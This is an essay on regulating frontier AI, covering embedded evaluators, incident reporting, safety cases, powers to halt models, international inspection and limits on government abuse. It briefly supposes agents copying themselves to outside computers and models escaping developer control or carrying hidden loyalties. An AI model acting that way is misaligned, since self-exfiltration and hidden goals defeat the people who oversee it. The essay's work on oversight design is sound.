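A regulator needs continuous access to frontier models, starting before developers use them internally, because the summer's incidents happened in testing and an intelligence explosion would start during internal use. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what would count as meaningful approval. An engineer who clicks "approve" on 500 changes a day, for example, is probably not exercising much judgment.

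A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require developers to report confidentially, every quarter and whenever something important changes, on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would give officials a warning, but officials would still be relying on the company's figures.

Embedded evaluators could check those figures. Amodei wants every frontier developer to host them to verify safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. His precedent is banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside banks.

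Anthropic has gone furthest in embedding outside evaluators. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR had less freedom when it investigated OpenAI in the summer. OpenAI has also promised to host embedded evaluators.

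Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he treats the arrangement as a pilot. The arrangement is also voluntary. Nuclear power regulation is a stronger model because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each plant, and the owner can't remove them.

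Regulators also need developers to report incidents by a legal deadline. Most existing deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents never has to report any. A deadline would work much better alongside a duty to monitor every agent that can reach the internet. The reporting requirement should also cover near misses, which California's threshold leaves out.

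Whistleblowers matter when a company hides what it knows. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but it covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden loyalty in a model would have to rely on more general laws. As developers automate their work, fewer people will be able to notice problems and report them.

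### Judging what they see

A regulator could demand safety cases from companies, like those Hastings-Woodhouse wants from a government project. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and a platform can't operate until the regulator accepts its case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out several kinds of argument for AI. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

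A case written before a large training run can't use test results from the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The case has to rest mainly on how the developer will guard the weights, watch the model during training and shut it down.

Amodei has suggested checkpoints that would require evidence of specific safety properties before a model that reaches a certain capability can advance or be used, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence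 Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that appear in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

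Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's proposal leaves out who would verify that companies respected the limits and what would happen if they didn't.

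A safety case is useful only if somebody competent reads it sceptically. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review later found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

Competent readers are expensive. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay their best researchers several times that. Two hundred specialists at $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year, which is twelve times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre and about a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's reported valuation. Congress already lets financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the ordinary scale, and it could do the same for AI specialists. Federal News Network's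 *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

Testers also need their own computers, because a developer can see which questions they ask when they test a model on its machines. Those computers need to be secure, because holding a copy of the weights makes the testers another target for thieves. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the government's classified cyber tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Using them looks like the quickest way to get testing capacity in the United States, although the Defense Department, which would choose the centres, is fighting one of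 the developers in court.

### The power to delay or halt

Anthropic changed its position on this within six months. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regulatory authority "with teeth". In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, officials could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

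Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that it would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the rival FRONTIER Act would. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considered it weaker than that act, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

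By 30 November the company's chief executive, Amodei, wanted to go further than the draft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. A public authority or licensed third party could block a model without proving imminent danger. I think this is the better standard, because an agency that has to wait for such proof will usually act too late. But the standard also gives officials much more discretion, which they could abuse.

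The US government can already block access to an AI model, but only by using a law written for another purpose. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June because of export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Export law lets officials act quickly, without having to show that a model is dangerous.

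### Checking other countries

In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that assessed the letter, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification technology together.

Some of this oversight is easier than it sounds. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^27 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take roughly 320,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Intelligence agencies can find a building like that, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

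Small violations are harder to catch. Better chips and training methods keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, and a country could spread the work over several sites. It could also run thousands of automated AI researchers on chips it bought for ordinary business. To detect that, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and no government lets its rivals see that today.

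Enemies have agreed to long-term inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years. Model weights would be harder to monitor this way because they can be carried out on a disk, while those inspectors were looking for large missiles leaving through a gate.

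### Capacities that restrain the government

A president who wanted AGI for himself could use an agency with all these powers, so the precondition has to include limits on the state. The first limits are independent appointment and funding. The Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms, and it pays its costs out of its own income, so neither the president nor Congress can withhold its funding. But long terms help only if the president can't dismiss people early. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal employment boards while their lawsuits continued, although it described the Federal Reserve as a special case. Congress can't be sure that courts would make the same exception for a new AI agency.

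Legislators and judges also need access to secret programmes. Congress set up its intelligence committees in the 1970s after investigating abuses by the CIA and other agencies. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president is allowed to inform only eight congressional leaders. Eight busy politicians without technical staff couldn't judge what a secret AGI project was training its models to do. They would need experts with security clearances who could examine the models directly, under an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic.

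The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress vote before the executive deploys a major AI system, in a procedure loosely modeled on Senate confirmation of senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants restrain the president because they have interests of their own, so it seems reasonable to require Congress's approval before AI replaces them. However, a president's own party might approve any deployment when it holds a majority.

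The most ambitious safeguard is to build AI that won't help officials break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, and that this is especially important for agents that do government work. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law on their principals' orders. If a president ordered a warrantless wiretap on a judge, an AI henchman would carry it out, while a law-following agent would refuse.

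This would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide now. It wouldn't stop a government that had first changed the law. It would also need an agent to follow the law as a court would probably read it, rather than as the president's lawyers had secretly interpreted it, and somebody would have to confirm that the version in use was the one that passed the tests. No government has required anything like this for its AI systems.

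### One model from training to release

Suppose that on 1 March a company finishes training a model that is clearly better than any before it. The company starts using the model for AI research on 15 March, gives it to selected partners on 1 May and releases it to the public on 1 July.

| Step | What a regulator must know | What it must decide | What it must be able to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
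| Training ends, 1 March | That the model exists, who can reach the weights, and early test results | Whether security is good enough to keep it | An order to isolate the weights |
| Internal research, 15 March | What the agents work on, and whether anyone monitors them | Whether to accept a safety case for internal use | Cutting the agents off from training systems |
| Selected partners, 1 May | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Which partners may have it, and for what | Blocking access for the rest |
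| Public release, 1 July | How long the safeguards hold against experts | Whether to allow, limit or delay release | A ban on release, with fines that hurt |
| Afterwards | Incidents, near misses and new tricks for misuse | Whether to withdraw the model | Shutting it down everywhere |

The last power disappears if the company publishes the weights, so a regulator would have to be more certain before allowing that.

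Under present rules, officials would get involved late. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, so the Commission should know that the model exists. California asks the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but normally only every three months. The NSA could ask for up to 30 days' access before the partners got the model, if it crossed the secret cyber threshold. That period would begin on 1 April at the earliest, when the model had already been doing AI research for 17 days. The Commission's power to restrict the model would be open to dispute until 1 July, after 108 days of internal use. By then, the company's best unreleased system could be nearly twice as capable as the model under review if capability doubled every four months, or more than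 100 times as capable if it doubled every half month.

The gap between 1 and 15 March comes from Anthropic's new voluntary rule that, for 14 days, it won't use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of future ones, though it may use the model for safety work. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay such research until between 30 April and 30 May. Testers would then have time for substantial work before the model was used to improve its successor. The law would also have to stop customers from using the model for the same research on 1 May.

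Suppose that on 10 April, an evaluator inside the company finds that some agents have copied themselves to outside computers. Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would have until 13 April to tell the Commerce Department, provided the danger counted as imminent. If the department then needed a week to prepare its case and the judge took four days, the order would come on 24 April, 14 days after the discovery, whereas the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

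American mine inspectors have a better procedure. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area at once, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards. An AI agency could be given a similar power to halt the use of a model for 14 days, after which use would resume unless a judge extended the halt.

### Would any government ever qualify?

The conditions for deployment might never be met. A legislature could effectively ban advanced AI without voting on a ban, by refusing to fund the agency, and officials could keep adding conditions. Nobody can write a conclusive safety case for a very advanced model, so a strict regulator might never accept one.

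Supporters can answer that most of the capacities are fairly ordinary. Other industries already have resident inspectors, reporting deadlines, well-paid regulators and emergency orders, and a country could probably set up most of these for AI within two or three years. Verifying foreign compliance and proving that an AI obeys the law are much harder, because both need research that may fail. A sensible rule would require these two only for systems so capable that a mistake could be permanent.

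The rules also have to cover what happens when the regulator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would assess models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. An agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would then be unable to stop a release. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

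Drug regulation has a better default, because a company can't sell a new drug until the US Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its target date for a decision. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has accepted these target dates. Fees would also make it harder for Congress to underfund an AI agency, but the agency would then depend partly on the companies it regulates.

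### Would delay help a less careful rival?

Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If companies trained three new frontier models a year and each 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, American developers would lose 270 days a year, which is most or all of that lead. With 30-day waits, they would lose three months a year. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because people and older models can continue research during the waits.

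Slowing down is still a serious sacrifice if China doesn't do the same. A rule that covers every American developer removes the fear of losing to a domestic competitor, but not to a foreign one. Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls on chips and better security against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whether that is enough depends on how well the controls work and whether the Chinese government sees the same dangers.

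Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes the opposite complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He can hardly believe that Anthropic is offering to wait only 14 days, and thinks developers should stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 90 days would add almost 18 months, which might be enough to finish building an agency that somebody had already started.

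### Would industry capture the regulator?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that compliance costs would burden the large labs less than the small companies that build models for businesses, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A high threshold can exempt the small companies. It is harder to keep the large labs from shaping the rules, since Anthropic has already drafted a bill to regulate itself.

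The draft also shows how capture could work day to day. It would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result, and it wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the risky mortgage securities they created.

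Embedding government staff doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners inside the big banks hadn't done more before the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one person told him that capture set in within three weeks. Amodei cites these embedded examiners as the precedent, so the system's failures deserve as much attention as its design. The agency could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself, moving them to another company every few years, and barring them from taking jobs at companies they had assessed. It would have to pay them well enough to accept those terms.

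### The power to stop is also a power to seize

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He considers the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). To stop a developer, a regulator must know where the developer's computers are, understand its models and be able to send people into its buildings, which is also most of what it would need to take over the developer.

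Giving the powers to inspect, halt and operate models to different bodies would help limit abuse. Inspectors would see everything but give no orders. A commission, with a judge to review its decisions, could order a halt but would have no copy of the weights and nobody trained to run them. Companies would run the models but couldn't overrule a halt. A halt should also bind the government, so that if a model is too dangerous for its developer to use, the army can't use it either. A president who abused the power to halt could then deprive others of a model but wouldn't gain one.

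The separation makes a necessary halt less likely to happen in time. Suppose an agency has a 90% chance of ordering a necessary halt in time and a 10% chance of helping a president abuse its powers. If a second, independent body with the same probabilities also has to agree, the chance of abuse falls to 1%, but the chance of a timely halt falls to 81%. Letting one body order a halt of a few days and requiring the other's approval to extend it avoids most of this loss, as long as the danger becomes clear before the initial halt ends.

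Separating the inspectors from the commissioners works only if both bodies are independent, which they are not if one president can dismiss them all. A president can also use a halt as a bargaining tool without taking over anything. The government could stop a company's best model on safety grounds, then quietly offer to let it return if the company supplied the army with an unrestricted version. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would make this riskier for the president, but courts tend to defer to the executive when it cites national security.

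In a war or an emergency, soldiers could occupy the data centres. Splitting the key to the weights wouldn't stop them from using a model that was already running, and some of the engineers might cooperate. The separation is weakest if the company's leaders side with the president, because together they would already have the computers, the weights and the staff. The inspectors might notice and tell Congress or the public. The only other safeguard would be employees and AI systems that refused to take part.

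Foreign governments might not find any of this reassuring. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that no existing institution could house AGI without inviting an immediate attack, because rivals would see it as a threat whether or not its owners controlled it. That may be too pessimistic, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and nobody attacked it. But even if an American commission, court and company balanced one another's power over the system, it would still be under American control, and China would have little reason to care which of them could switch it off.
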